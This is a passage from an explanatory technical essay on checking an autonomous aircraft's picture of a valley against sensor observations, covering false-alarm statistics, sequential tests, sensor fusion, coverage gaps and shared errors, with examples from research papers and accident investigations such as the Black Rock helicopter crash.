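A chi-square threshold or conformal prediction controls the false-alarm rate of a single comparison. The valley never looks exactly as it did in last week's satellite image, and an aircraft makes thousands of comparisons during a flight, nearly all of them when nothing relevant is wrong. Even a low rate per comparison can therefore produce several false alarms per flight.

### Harmless differences

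| Cause | Example in the valley | Does the difference exist in the world? | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | The trees along the road have lost their leaves | Yes | Predicting the season, or giving vegetation less weight |
| Traffic | A tractor is on the road | Yes | Ignoring ordinary vehicles on roads |
| Weather | Rain has darkened the road, or haze hides the barn | Yes, but the barn hasn't changed | Adding the weather to the sensor model |
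| Shadow | The cliff's shadow has moved across the field | Only the light has changed | Rendering the scene for the time of day, or comparing shapes |
| Viewing angle | The barn hides part of the field that the survey showed | No | Rendering the scene from the aircraft's actual position |
| Poor alignment | Thin lines of difference run along both sides of the bridge | No | Better registration, or a tolerance of a few pixels |

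Which remedy will work depends partly on whether the difference is real. A second sensor would confirm a tractor on the road, so only a rule about which differences matter can suppress that alarm. A second sensor would be less likely to confirm a difference caused by an alignment error, unless both sensors relied on the same faulty position. Shadows are a borderline case. *Curriculum-guided Change Detection Training* (2026), a paper on cameras that watch for ice falling from glaciers, classes shadows and temporary obstructions as "pseudo-changes" that software should learn to ignore.

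Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, tested how often software reports changes that don't exist. Tan rendered 40 street panoramas from San Francisco twice each, as a narrow-angle and a wide-angle camera would have recorded them. Both images in each pair showed the same street at the same moment, but a vision-language model (software that answers questions about images) reported a physical change in 23 of the 40 pairs. It most often reported changes to street furniture or building facades. After Tan converted both images to a common field of view, the model reported a change in only 2 pairs.

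Even with a fixed field of view, a second photograph of an unchanged street shifted the model's scores for qualities such as greenery and building condition. The average shift was two-thirds as large as the difference between two streets in the same city. About half of the variance in these shifts came from the scoring itself, which depended on factors such as the order of the questions. Measurements of haze, brightness, sharpness and similar properties explained almost none of the shift, so correcting the images for them would have helped little.

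Image processing can also create differences. *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026) compared overhead images of unchanged places that differed only in their level of compression. A change detector flagged 5.8 to 8.8 percent of the images when neural networks had enlarged them fourfold, compared with 3.2 percent when simple interpolation had. An aircraft that sharpens its camera images with a neural network may therefore raise more false alarms than one that does not.

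*Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) reports that misalignment between images produces false changes mainly around the edges of objects. On satellite images with 10-metre pixels, its own method's score fell from 84.6 to 70.2 percent as the misalignment grew, even though the method had been trained on images with the same misalignment. In large-scale tests that included aerial photographs of Lille from 2018 and 2021, *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision* (2026) found that other detectors raised many false alarms over shadows and slightly misaligned buildings. The paper's own detector raised fewer but was more likely to miss real changes.

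Differences in light may matter even when they affect only a small part of an image. *GS-Pool* (2026) compared photographs of unchanged scenes from two sessions with different lighting. Three detection methods wrongly flagged an average of 1.0 to 1.7 percent of the pixels. One percent of a 3-million-pixel image is 30,000 pixels, thirty times the area of the bridge at 2 kilometres.

*A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026) describes drone flights with a camera that records many wavelengths of light. Real but irrelevant objects caused many of the alarms. Over Memphis, the software detected an inflatable tank and a command canopy, but it also flagged traffic cones, drainage grates, mismatched tiles on a path, and stretches of road. The researchers chose the alarm threshold by eye to suit these flights, so the software might do worse on new ones.

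### Thousands of comparisons in one flight

One check per second for two hours makes 7,200 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check, the average flight has about seven false alarms. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the rate per check and n is the number of checks. With p = 0.001 and n = 7,200, this is more than 99.9 percent, so almost every flight would have a false alarm. To keep the probability for the whole flight at 1 percent, p has to be about 1.4 in a million.

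Such a low false-alarm rate makes real errors harder to detect. If the residuals are Gaussian, the threshold has to rise from 3.3 to 4.8 standard deviations. A test of the bridge's sideways position would then detect a 15-pixel shift in about 57 percent of frames instead of 96 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the residuals are Gaussian. With the t-distribution from the earlier example, residuals exceed 4.8 standard deviations about once in 640 checks. The average flight then has about 11 false alarms, although the designer planned for only one flight in 100 to have a false alarm.

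### When successive frames share their errors

Successive frames are rarely independent. The same shadow may cross the field for several minutes, and an error in heading can last as long. Correlation groups the frames with false alarms into runs but doesn't change their average number. If each run lasts ten frames and the false alarm rate is 0.1 percent per frame, the average flight still has about seven frames with a false alarm, but only 0.7 runs, and nearly half of all flights have no false alarms.

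To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole flight at 1 percent, the designer can now allow about 14 false alarms per million frames instead of 1.4. The threshold falls from 4.8 to 4.3 standard deviations, and the test detects the 15-pixel shift in about 74 percent of frames.

Aviation engineers use a similar calculation for satellite navigation. In *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022) describe an updated form of the integrity check that the runway study adapted. They multiply the probability of an alert at one moment by a number of effective samples, and keep the result within 5 alerts in 10 million hours. For undetected position errors, they count at most 360 to 450 effective samples per hour, because an error matters only if it lasts longer than the few seconds allowed for an alert. The number for false alerts can be different.

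Engineers can estimate the effective number by simulation. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* simulates an hour of gradually changing errors and compares the risk over that hour with the risk at a single moment. A US and European working group, the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), uses a simpler method for landings, accepting a budget written for 15 seconds as adequate for a 150-second approach because the errors are correlated over that time. A designer of a scene comparison would need recorded flights to make a similar allowance, since shadows, haze and map errors last for different lengths of time.

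### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one flight in 100 has a real error in its picture. The check detects 95 percent of these errors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound flights. (With independent checks, even this requires a rate of about 7 in a million per check.) In 10,000 flights, there are

- 100 flights with a real error, of which 95 raise an alarm
- 9,900 sound flights, of which 495 raise an alarm

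Only 95 of the 590 flights with an alarm, or about 16 percent, have a real error. A flight without an alarm has about a 0.05 percent probability of an error, so the absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm.

Even if the check caught every error, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only to 17 percent. Cutting false alarms from 5 percent of error-free flights to 1 percent would raise that share to 49 percent, and reaching 90 percent would require cutting them to about 0.1 percent. The share also depends on how common errors are where the aircraft flies. In a sector where one flight in ten has an error, 68 percent of the original check's alarms would be correct.

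Tan's street photographs show the same effect with real data. Overall, one in twelve pairs of visits had redevelopment between them. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest changes in a combined score, only one in five did, and three-quarters of the redevelopments were outside that tenth. The dataset contains an unusually large share of redeveloped streets, so a map of a whole city would have a higher proportion of false alarms.

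### Waiting for more frames

Requiring a difference to persist is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. The following example assumes that frames are independent and uses the four-landmark test, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame and detects a 15-pixel shift of the bridge in 72 percent of frames.

| Rule | Sound flights with a false alarm | Chance of an alarm within three frames of the shift |
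|---|---|---|
| One frame | more than 99.9% | 98% |
| Two frames out of three | 1.4% | 81% |
| Three frames in a row | less than 0.001% | 37% |

Requiring an alarm in two out of three frames looks like a good compromise, with a delay of one or two seconds, or up to 120 metres of flight. But all of these rules are less effective when false alarms are correlated between frames. If a false alarm has an 80 percent chance of continuing into the next frame, the rate for three in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the single-frame rate, so waiting removes only about a third of the false alarms.

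Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how using several frames affects a perception monitor, software that warns when another program may have missed something. Their monitor examines the internal activity of a network that finds vehicles and pedestrians in laser scans. They tested it on 6,019 frames of city driving, and the network had missed at least one object in 15 percent of them. At a fixed threshold, using four frames instead of one reduced false alarms from 47 to 37 percent of frames where the network missed nothing, but it also reduced the share of misses caught from 74 to 66 percent.

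When Yatbaz and colleagues lowered the threshold until the monitor caught 95 percent of the misses, it raised false alarms on 76 percent of frames with no misses, compared with 82 percent for the single-frame version. At that setting, about 18 percent of alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15 percent expected from choosing frames at random. They recommend combining the monitor with other evidence.

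A sequential test accumulates evidence and lets its strength determine the delay. The cumulative sum test, for example, adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after each frame and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Suppose the test looks for the bridge shifted to the right by 1.5 standard deviations, or 4.5 pixels. With Gaussian errors, the total S changes by

S ← max(0, S + 1.5z − 1.125)

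where z is the normalised residual. If nothing is wrong, S tends to drift back to zero. With independent frames and an alarm threshold of 13.5, the probability of a false alarm in a two-hour flight is at most about 1 percent. A shift of 4.5 pixels raises S by about 1.1 per frame, so the alarm takes about 12 seconds. A 15-pixel shift takes about three. The single-frame test with the same false-alarm rate per flight would need an average of 38 minutes to detect the smaller shift.

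By then, the aircraft would have left the valley. But even in 12 seconds it flies 720 metres. The test also accumulates harmless errors. If the whole map is shifted 4.5 metres to one side, the test will raise an alarm almost as reliably as it would for a moved bridge.

### A comparison that accumulates evidence

*FOCUS* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines accumulated evidence with rendered scenes. A wheeled robot drives through a warehouse and builds a 3D map with Gaussian splatting. On later visits, the software renders each object as it should appear, compares it with the camera image and the measured depth, and updates the probabilities that the object is still there, is gone, or has been replaced by a similar one.

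Several parts of the method reduce false alarms. The software subtracts the typical residual of all visible objects from each one, so a change in exposure that affects the whole image doesn't make every box look different. It limits the influence of any single frame. It also gives less weight to repeated views from the same direction. The n-th view has a weight of

wₙ = √n − √(n−1)

so the weights of 100 such views add up to 10 instead of 100. To set the alarm threshold, the software replays the original recording against its own map. Any difference it finds there must come from rendering or sensor errors, because nothing in the warehouse has changed.

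In simulated visits where nothing had changed, Xu and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 10.3 percent of objects in a small warehouse and 3.2 percent in a large one. The other methods wrongly flagged between 14.6 and 55.9 percent, and the highest rate came from one that deletes an object after a single poor match. When objects had changed, Xu and colleagues' method detected all of them in the small warehouse, and 68 percent of replacements and 83 percent of removals in the large one.

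The method still raises too many false alarms for an unattended flight. At a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent, a valley with 200 mapped objects would produce about six even if nothing had changed. Real changes can also cause false alarms nearby. Removing a box exposed sides of neighbouring boxes that the robot had never photographed, and the software flagged those boxes too. A collapsed bridge could expose part of the riverbank and produce a second alarm there. In real warehouse tests, errors in position and depth raised the calibrated threshold, and the method missed 15 to 28 percent of the changed volume.

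### Adding a second sensor

If two sensors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in the same frame once in a million frames. But if each sensor independently detects 95 percent of real errors, requiring both to agree reduces detection to about 90 percent. The aircraft also has to carry the second sensor, and in haze a rule that requires an infrared camera and a daylight camera to agree may never raise an alarm.

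Extra checks can remove most false alarms while missing only a few more real targets. *Wireless Networks That See* (2026) simulated mobile-phone masts that detect drones from radio echoes. Checking whether the echoes were consistent in space, time and transmitted signal cut false detections from an average of 30.7 to 0.3 per scene, while the share of drones detected fell only from 97.5 to 94.4 percent. In scenes based on a map, the reduction in false detections was smaller, from 8.7 to 1.9, and the share of drones detected fell from 84.2 to 80.6 percent.

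Sensors can also agree on something that isn't there. In a similar simulation, *When Weak Reports Matter* (Lin, 2026) found that several receivers could place a drone at the same false position because a wall had reflected its echo to all of them. Lin's method combines strong and weak echoes from different receivers to recover drones that a stricter rule misses. Requiring a third receiver for these extra detections cut the false ones from 25 to 9 in eight selected scenes, but in a larger test with reflecting walls, it also lost most of the drones the method had recovered.

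### Ignoring what doesn't matter

Planners can reduce false alarms by checking only what the mission depends on. If 10 of the 200 objects in the valley matter, the 3.2 percent rate gives an average of 0.3 false alarms instead of six. But the system would then miss a new air-defence battery in the field unless planners had included unexpected vehicles in the checks.

The relative costs of the two kinds of error can set the threshold. An alarm is worthwhile if the probability of a real error exceeds

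P = F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing the error. If a missed bridge collapse is 20 times as costly as an unnecessary abort, the threshold is about 5 percent. If a false alarm about the barn costs as much as missing its loss, the threshold for the barn is 50 percent.

*StateScribe* (2026), a system that reports what has changed since a person last visited a place, uses the opposite ratio. Its instructions to a vision model describe a false alarm as 100 times worse than a miss, which corresponds to a threshold of about 99 percent. StateScribe also instructs the model to ignore lighting, viewpoint, small movements, changes in quantity, and people. These rules may be sensible for an everyday assistant, but a reconnaissance aircraft that followed them could miss a company of soldiers.

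Instructions alone may also have a limited effect on false alarms. Tan tried three definitions of change on pairs of street photographs. Even with the strictest one, the model reported a change in 74 percent of the pairs that human reviewers had labelled unchanged. Some of these reports were probably correct, because the reviewers had recorded only substantial redevelopment.

### How operators respond

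Human-factors researchers describe a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that is usually false. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for scene comparison. If operators acted on only 16 percent of alarms because only 16 percent had been right, they would act on about 15 of the 95 correct alarms in the earlier example, so a check that detects 95 percent of errors would lead to action on only about 15 percent of them.

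Designers may also stop acting on unreliable alarms, as Uber's designers may have done with hazard detections from their test vehicle. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) explains why aviation limits false alerts. Without a limit, engineers could reduce undetected errors by issuing alerts more often, but the interruptions could make the system impractical or even unsafe.

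In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) simulated reconnaissance by one to five drones that searched for fires, vehicle collisions and oil spills. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions, but the median mission sent back 37 images. The median share of images that showed the incident ranged from 57 percent for wildfires to 95 percent for oil spills. At 57 percent, an operator who checked 37 images would find about 16 false alarms.

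On real missions, a smaller share of the reported images would probably be correct, because every simulated mission contained an incident. On a mission without one, every reported image would be a false alarm. Sautenkov and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds on the same maps they used for the test. They suggest ranking the images, grouping neighbouring ones into a single report, and letting operators adjust the threshold. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether these measures would help.

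### What an alarm-free test proves

Suppose engineers fly 64 sound missions and the check never raises an alarm. If the flights are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the false-alarm rate per flight is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of flights. For 64 flights, the bound is 4.6 percent. A check that raises a false alarm on one flight in 50 has about a 27 percent chance of passing this test, and at the base rate of one error per 100 flights, most of its alarms would be false. Lin calculates the same bound for smaller tests, 8.9 percent for 32 trials and 17.1 percent for 16.

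To put an upper bound below 1 percent on the false-alarm rate per flight, the engineers need 299 flights without a false alarm. If one of those flights has a false alarm, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent, and bringing it back below 1 percent takes 473 flights in total with no further false alarms. Counting each flight's 7,200 frames as separate trials wouldn't help, because frames from the same flight share many of the same errors.

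Flights can share errors too. In Tan's data, streets photographed during the same months had related errors, partly because their trees were all in leaf or all bare. Photographing more streets in those months could reduce uncertainty only up to a point. Similarly, 299 flights over the same valley in one dry week would reveal little about false alarms in snow.

Lin's simulations show that a test with no false alarms can be misleading. The method raised no alarms in 1,152 scenes without drones, which puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at about 0.3 percent for scenes of that kind. In a separate set of scenes, where Lin added three slow-moving objects that weren't drones, the method raised false alarms in 15 of 16.

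## Missing information in the data and in the view

If a flight raises no alarms, the system's picture may be right, or the check may have had little to compare. The incomplete data that UNIDIR warns about can take four forms in a scene comparison.

| Gap | Example in the valley | What might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody surveyed the place | The satellite image ends at the ridge, and the next valley is blank | A new survey |
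| The survey is too old or too coarse | An elevation model with one height every 30 metres doesn't show a pylon | Newer or finer data |
| Something blocks or degrades the view | Cloud covers the bridge, or the barn hides part of the field | Another angle, another time, or a radar that works through cloud |
| The sensor can't register the property that matters | A camera records the bridge but not how much weight it can bear | A different kind of sensor, or an engineer's inspection |

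The anticipated scene has gaps where surveys are missing or poor, and the observed scene has gaps where the view is blocked or the sensor is unsuitable. The system cannot calculate a residual in either kind of gap. Software that needs a value everywhere may fill the gaps with "empty". If the map stores an unsurveyed valley as empty ground, the check will raise a false alarm over every ordinary barn there, and a route planner may send the aircraft into a hill.

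In March 2017, an Irish Coast Guard helicopter on its way to refuel at night struck Black Rock, a small island off County Mayo, killing all four crew members. According to *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland 14 March 2017* (2021), the final report of Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit, the helicopter was flying 200 feet above the sea. It carried a system that checks stored databases for hazards ahead. The helicopter magazine Vertical reports that Honeywell, which made the system, told investigators after the crash that the island was missing from the terrain database and its lighthouse from the obstacle database. The look-ahead function therefore could not warn the crew of either.

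In June 2013, a pilot emailed colleagues to warn that the lighthouse didn't appear in the system, according to Vertical's *Pilots complained of obstacles years before fatal Irish Coast Guard S-92 crash*. Later that month, a pilot told the manufacturer that several local islands and lighthouses were missing, and the manufacturer opened an inquiry but closed it without action. Crews with recent local knowledge compensated by crossing the island with plenty of height, sometimes at 900 feet or more, according to AIN's *Bad Night At Black Rock* (2022). The crew on the accident flight had not flown in the area for some time.

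Some of the missing information was on board the helicopter. Its moving map showed anything from no information about Black Rock to a detailed entry, depending on which chart the crew selected (AIN, 2017). The database was not the only problem, as the AAIU made 42 safety recommendations. But comparing the helicopter's own data sources before take-off could have revealed this gap without any sensor.

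### Why "not seen" differs from "not there"

Suppose the bridge is in the pre-mission data, and the probability that it is intact is 0.90. The aircraft takes an image of the site, and the detector reports no bridge. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bridge is intact becomes

P = P₀(1 − d) / [P₀(1 − d) + (1 − P₀)(1 − f)]

where P₀ is the earlier probability, d is the chance of detecting an intact bridge, and f is the false-detection rate, the chance of reporting a bridge where there is none. Let f be 0.05. With a clear view, d might be 0.80, which gives

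0.90 × 0.20 / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.65

If cloud blocks most of the view and d is only 0.10, the result is

0.90 × 0.90 / (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.895

The detector's output is the same in both cases, but only the clear view gives much reason to doubt the bridge.

| View | Chance of detecting an intact bridge | Probability intact if not detected | Probability intact if detected |
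|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Equally likely to be clear or mostly blocked | 45% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Mostly blocked | 10% | 0.895 | 0.95 |
| Completely blocked | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the view is completely blocked, the detector reports a bridge equally often whether or not there is one, so its output has no value as evidence.

The computer therefore needs a detection probability for this image, based on range, haze, light and anything in the way. An average from test flights can be badly wrong. If the software treated three images of cloud as independent clear views and applied the 80 percent figure to each, it would lower the probability that the bridge is intact to about 0.08. With the correct figure of 10 percent, three independent images would lower it only to 0.88. Even that would probably be too low, because one cloud may block the view in all three images, which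 would then provide little more information than one.

The software should also judge whether the view is clear by checking something other than the bridge. If the road junction and the riverbanks beside the bridge are sharp, the view is clear. If the software infers a blocked view from the missing bridge itself, it will mistake every destroyed bridge for a hidden one.

### Looking behind the missing object

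A sensor that measures distance allows a more direct test. *Khronos* (Schmid, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes a mapping system for robots that return to places where things may have moved. Its object records contain only sightings, so a chair that doesn't appear again could be gone or just out of view. Schmid and colleagues call this the "evidence-of-absence vs. absence-of-evidence problem".

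Their software stores lines of sight from the robot to the walls and other background surfaces it has measured. If a line passes through the chair's old position and ends on a wall behind it, the chair was gone at that moment. If the line ends within 30 centimetres of the chair's stored surface, the measurement fits a chair that is still there. If it ends well in front, something was in the way, and the measurement provides no evidence about the chair. The software treats an object as gone only if at least 60 percent of the lines within five seconds indicate that it is gone.

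In a simulated office where the robot's position estimates drifted, the method found 52 percent of the changes on average over the run, and 26 percent of the changes it reported were real. A comparison method found 34 percent of the changes, and 10 percent of those it reported were real. Changes that the robot had not yet had a chance to observe counted as misses, so some of the misses come from gaps in coverage.

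In *Online Geometric Change Detection via Scene Decomposition*, Thorne, Chua and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a visibility test matters. With sponsorship from the US Army Research Laboratory, they drove a robot with a laser scanner around an Army site in Maryland and moved objects between passes. Their software compares 3D points from earlier and later passes. It accepts a point as a change only if the other pass measured something behind it, which shows that the scanner could see that spot during that pass.

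Across two patrols with 22 planned changes, the full method detected an average of 98 percent of the changes and reported about four false ones per patrol. Without the visibility test, it reported more than 400 false changes per patrol. But the test slightly reduced the share of changed objects that the software recovered almost completely, from 94 to 89 percent.

Thorne and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of a car park. About 89 percent of the points it marked as changed matched changes found by an offline method. The offline method marked many other changes, partly because it also counts a place as changed if only one visit covered it.

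A similar rule could apply to an aircraft's images of the bridge. If an image shows water where the deck should be, the bridge is probably gone, but if it shows cloud, there is no evidence either way. A visibility test doesn't help with changes the software doesn't check for. By default, Thorne and colleagues' method assumes the ground stays the same and compares only what stands on it. On a battlefield, it could miss a crater or trench in full view of the scanner.

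### Maps with an "unknown" state

Robots often store what they learn about a place in an occupancy map, which divides space into cells and gives each one a probability of containing something. Cells usually start at 0.5. Each laser reading lowers the probability in the cells the beam passed through and raises it in the cell where the beam ended, but leaves the cells beyond unchanged. Software can therefore treat cells near 0.5 as unknown, keep planned routes out of them, and exclude them from the scene comparison.

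A single occupancy probability can't distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. If one beam passes through a cell and another ends there, the probability may return to 0.5, the same as in a cell that no beam has reached. The conflict deserves attention because it might come from a moving truck or a faulty sensor, while the unobserved cell still needs to be scanned.

Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, distinguishes unobserved cells from cells with conflicting evidence. It divides belief about each cell among "occupied", "empty" and "either", in shares that add up to 1. In an unobserved cell, all the belief is on "either". A cell with conflicting evidence might have 0.45 on "occupied", 0.45 on "empty" and 0.10 on "either".

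In *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025), Schubert, Kamrani and Gustavi of the Swedish Defence Research Agency apply this theory to a simulated drone that searches an area for targets. When the drone detects a target directly below, the software assigns a belief of 0.7 to "target". When it detects nothing there, the software assigns 0.3 to "empty" and leaves 0.7 on "either". The belief in "empty" is lower because the sensor recognises targets but cannot directly confirm their absence.

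Schubert and colleagues reduce both figures with distance, using a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation equals the sensor's range of 100 metres. The belief in "empty" therefore falls from 0.3 below the drone to about 0.18 at the edge of the range. In the valley, one distant look at the field should likewise count for less than a flight over it.

Dempster's rule combines the observations. If three independent passes directly overhead find nothing, with no time between them, the belief in "empty" is 0.30 after the first pass, 0.51 after the second and 0.66 after the third. About a third of the belief is still on "either". If the belief in a target was already 0.70 and one pass finds nothing, the result is 0.62 for "target", 0.11 for "empty" and 0.27 for "either".

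Stored knowledge also ages in this model, at a rate that depends on the surrounding cells. At each time step, a cell's belief in "empty" becomes the geometric mean of its own value and those of its eight neighbours, because a target in a neighbouring cell might move in. A neighbour that has never been observed has a belief in "empty" of zero, which makes the whole mean zero. Knowledge of empty ground therefore disappears from the edges of the observed area inward, one cell per step, until the drone looks again. This is reasonable when the targets are trucks but too pessimistic when they are buildings.

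Schubert and colleagues judged the drone's behaviour from simulations without a quantitative evaluation, so their study shows how such a map might work but doesn't measure how well. Their simulated sensor also never reported a target where there was none. To choose a route, the software has to convert beliefs into ordinary probabilities, which it does by dividing the belief assigned to "either" equally between the two possibilities. An unobserved cell and a cell with a belief of 0.45 on each side then both get a probability of 0.5, so the distinction between missing and balanced evidence is lost again.

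Dempster's rule can also hide conflict between sensors. Suppose a camera gives a belief of 0.9 that the bridge is there, a radar gives 0.9 that it isn't, and each leaves 0.1 on "either". Their conflict has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The rule discards this amount and rescales the rest to about 0.47 for "there", 0.47 for "not there" and 0.05 for "either". A system that looks for errors should store the 0.81, because it measures how strongly the sensors disagree.

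### Generating scenes that perception may have missed

An "unknown" label doesn't show whether the gap endangers the mission. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to estimate this danger for self-driving cars. A failure detector checks the car's perception software for inconsistencies. A generator then produces other plausible versions of the surroundings, and a risk estimator compares how dangerous the planned path is in the perceived scene and in the alternatives.

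If the radar detects an obstacle that the camera misses, the car's software may dismiss the radar report as false. The generator puts the obstacle back. Because the radar may not show what kind of obstacle it is, the generator can produce several scenes, for example one with a car and one with a pedestrian. The software then predicts many possible movements of the surrounding traffic and gives each a cost, such as one that rises as another vehicle gets closer. The risk is

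R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the plausible scene. In the best-performing version, θ is the level that 99 percent of the costs in the perceived scene stay below.

Suppose the aircraft's radar detects a cable across the valley and its camera doesn't. In the perceived scene, 99 percent of the predicted flight paths stay at least 80 metres from any obstacle. With the cable added, only 5 percent do. R is then at least 1 − 0.05/0.99, or about 95 percent, and the aircraft should not continue on that path. If the cable is well away from the route and 98 percent of the paths still stay at least 80 metres from any obstacle, the lower bound on R is about 1 percent. Antonante and colleagues raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds 90 percent.

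The test covered 100 simulated driving scenarios with errors such as missed obstacles, obstacles that didn't exist, and wrong speeds. The car collided in 24 of them. The best version of the method raised an alarm in 22 of these and in 5 of the 76 scenarios without a collision, for an F1 score of 0.86. The first alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision. The best older method also caught 22 of the 24 collisions but raised false alarms in 57 of the other scenarios, for an F1 score of 0.43. Checking whether an error affects the planned path can therefore remove most false alarms without missing more collisions.

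The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results because it adds a margin for the limited number of predictions. With 1,000 predictions per scene, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, more than the 1 percent of costs above θ in the best-performing version. Taken literally, the formula would never raise an alarm in that version, so the guarantee doesn't seem to cover it. About 15,000 predictions per scene would reduce the margin to 1 percentage point.

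The results also depend heavily on the generator, which Antonante and colleagues did not build in full. They gave it the type of failure as an input, and it created the plausible scene by adding small random errors to the true scene, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres for position. The F1 score therefore measures how well the risk estimator works when it is given a nearly correct alternative.

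In real use, the true scene must be among those the generator considers. Antonante and colleagues argue that it will be if at least one perception module produced the correct result. That condition isn't met for a cable that no sensor has detected and no map contains. When the failure detector provides too little information, they suggest borrowing from planning methods that add possible obstacles in hidden areas. For example, the aircraft could assume that an air-defence battery may be behind the ridge. But if it treats every hill as equally likely to hide one, it may have no acceptable route left, so planners would need to estimate how likely such threats are.

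### What silence is worth

In the earlier example, where the check detected 95 percent of errors, the probability of an error after a flight without an alarm was about 0.05 percent. If the pre-mission data cover only 60 percent of the route, and errors are equally likely anywhere along it, the check can detect only 57 percent of errors. The probability of an error after a flight without an alarm then rises to about 0.46 percent, more than eight times as high.

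The check would flag no errors on the unsurveyed 40 percent of the route whether the picture was right or wrong, so the absence of a flag leaves the probability of an error unchanged, as it did for the bridge behind complete cloud. The error rate may also be higher on this part of the route than elsewhere, because planners had less information when they built the picture.

A disagreement between the anticipated and observed scenes can still be useful where the survey is poor. In October 2021, the US Navy submarine USS Connecticut struck an uncharted seabed feature, injuring 11 crew members. Cavanaugh (2021), in *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object*, describes the area as poorly surveyed but calls the accident preventable. He attributes it to errors in navigation planning, the watch team's work, and risk management.

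The Navy already had rules for uncertain charts. Navigators should consider the quality of the survey and the age of the chart, and recommend when to post extra crew on watch. The crew member who tracks the submarine's position must compare the measured water depth with the charted depth and report differences beyond a set limit. Water much shallower than charted is a reason for caution, even if the chart is poor. Even when the depths agree, there may be an uncharted rock ahead.

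A scene comparison should therefore report its coverage as well as its alarms. It could mark each object the mission depends on as "matches", "differs" or "not checked", with the reason and the estimated detection probability. For example, it might report that seven of ten objects match, cloud hides the bridge, and two others lie outside the surveyed area. The operator could then send the aircraft back to look again at the bridge.

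Operators may learn to ignore a long list of unchecked objects, as they may with false alarms, and the detection probabilities are estimates that may be least accurate in smoke or snow, where they matter most. These are reasons to keep such a report short, but reducing it to a single percentage would be worse. The bridge covers only about 1,000 square metres, so the system could report more than 99.9 percent coverage of a 5-square-kilometre valley even if its sensors never observed the bridge.

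## When the two scenes agree and both are wrong

Even if the check covers everything the mission depends on, a match between the two scenes is evidence only if a wrong picture would probably have produced a mismatch. The likelihood ratio here is the probability of a match if the picture is right, divided by the probability of a match if it is wrong. If a right picture almost always produces a match and a wrong one does so 5 percent of the time, the ratio is about 20. If a shared error makes a wrong picture match as often as a right one, the ratio is 1, and the match is not evidence that the picture is right.

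Suppose one picture in 100 is wrong, and a fifth of the wrong pictures contain a shared error that the check can never detect. Suppose also that the check detects the other errors in 95 percent of comparisons and never raises a false alarm. One match lowers the probability that the picture is wrong from 1 percent to 0.24 percent. A second, independent match lowers it to 0.20 percent. Nearly all the remaining errors are shared ones, so a hundred matches give an operator hardly better evidence than two.

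### How both scenes come to contain the same error

When both scenes contain the same error, the cause is usually a shared source. Suppose an analyst marked the weir in the valley as a bridge on the map, and engineers trained the aircraft's bridge detector on images that the same analyst had labelled. The map shows a bridge, the detector identifies the weir as one, and the residual is close to zero. Sources that look separate can also share an origin, since two maps may come from one survey and two intelligence reports from one informant.

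An error can also enter during the flight. The software might mistake a line of foam for a pontoon bridge and add the bridge to its picture. The next anticipated scene then includes the bridge, the software misreads the foam again, and the two scenes agree. The check is likely to catch the mistake only in the first frame, before the anticipated scene includes the bridge.

Finally, an opponent may arrange the scene to look the way the aircraft's planners expect.

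### Predicting from the running picture

Misread data are most dangerous when the system bases its predictions on the picture it updates throughout the mission. Jha and colleagues base their safety argument, which they call model-centred assurance, on such predictions.

The argument starts by separating perception from action. Planning a route may require AI, but ordinary software can check whether the route is safe, and engineers know how to verify ordinary software. That check relies on the picture, so the picture's accuracy becomes the central problem. The picture needs only to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the picture is also safe in the world. If the picture includes a pylon that doesn't exist, the aircraft may take an unnecessary detour, but if it omits a real one, the aircraft may crash.

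Jha and colleagues doubt that testing or better image classifiers can provide this accuracy. They cite a RAND estimate that it could take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of test miles to show that a self-driving car is acceptably safe. Because changing a few pixels can change a classifier's output, they expect learned perception to keep failing more often than is acceptable in a safety-critical system. They therefore look for a design in which the rest of the system detects these failures.

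The Uber crash illustrates what Jha and colleagues want to avoid. According to the official accident record, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two before switching to bicycle, unknown, and bicycle again. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never predicted her path correctly. Jha and colleagues argue that a system's picture of a scene contains much more accumulated information than a single sensor reading, and that one reading should rarely overwrite it.

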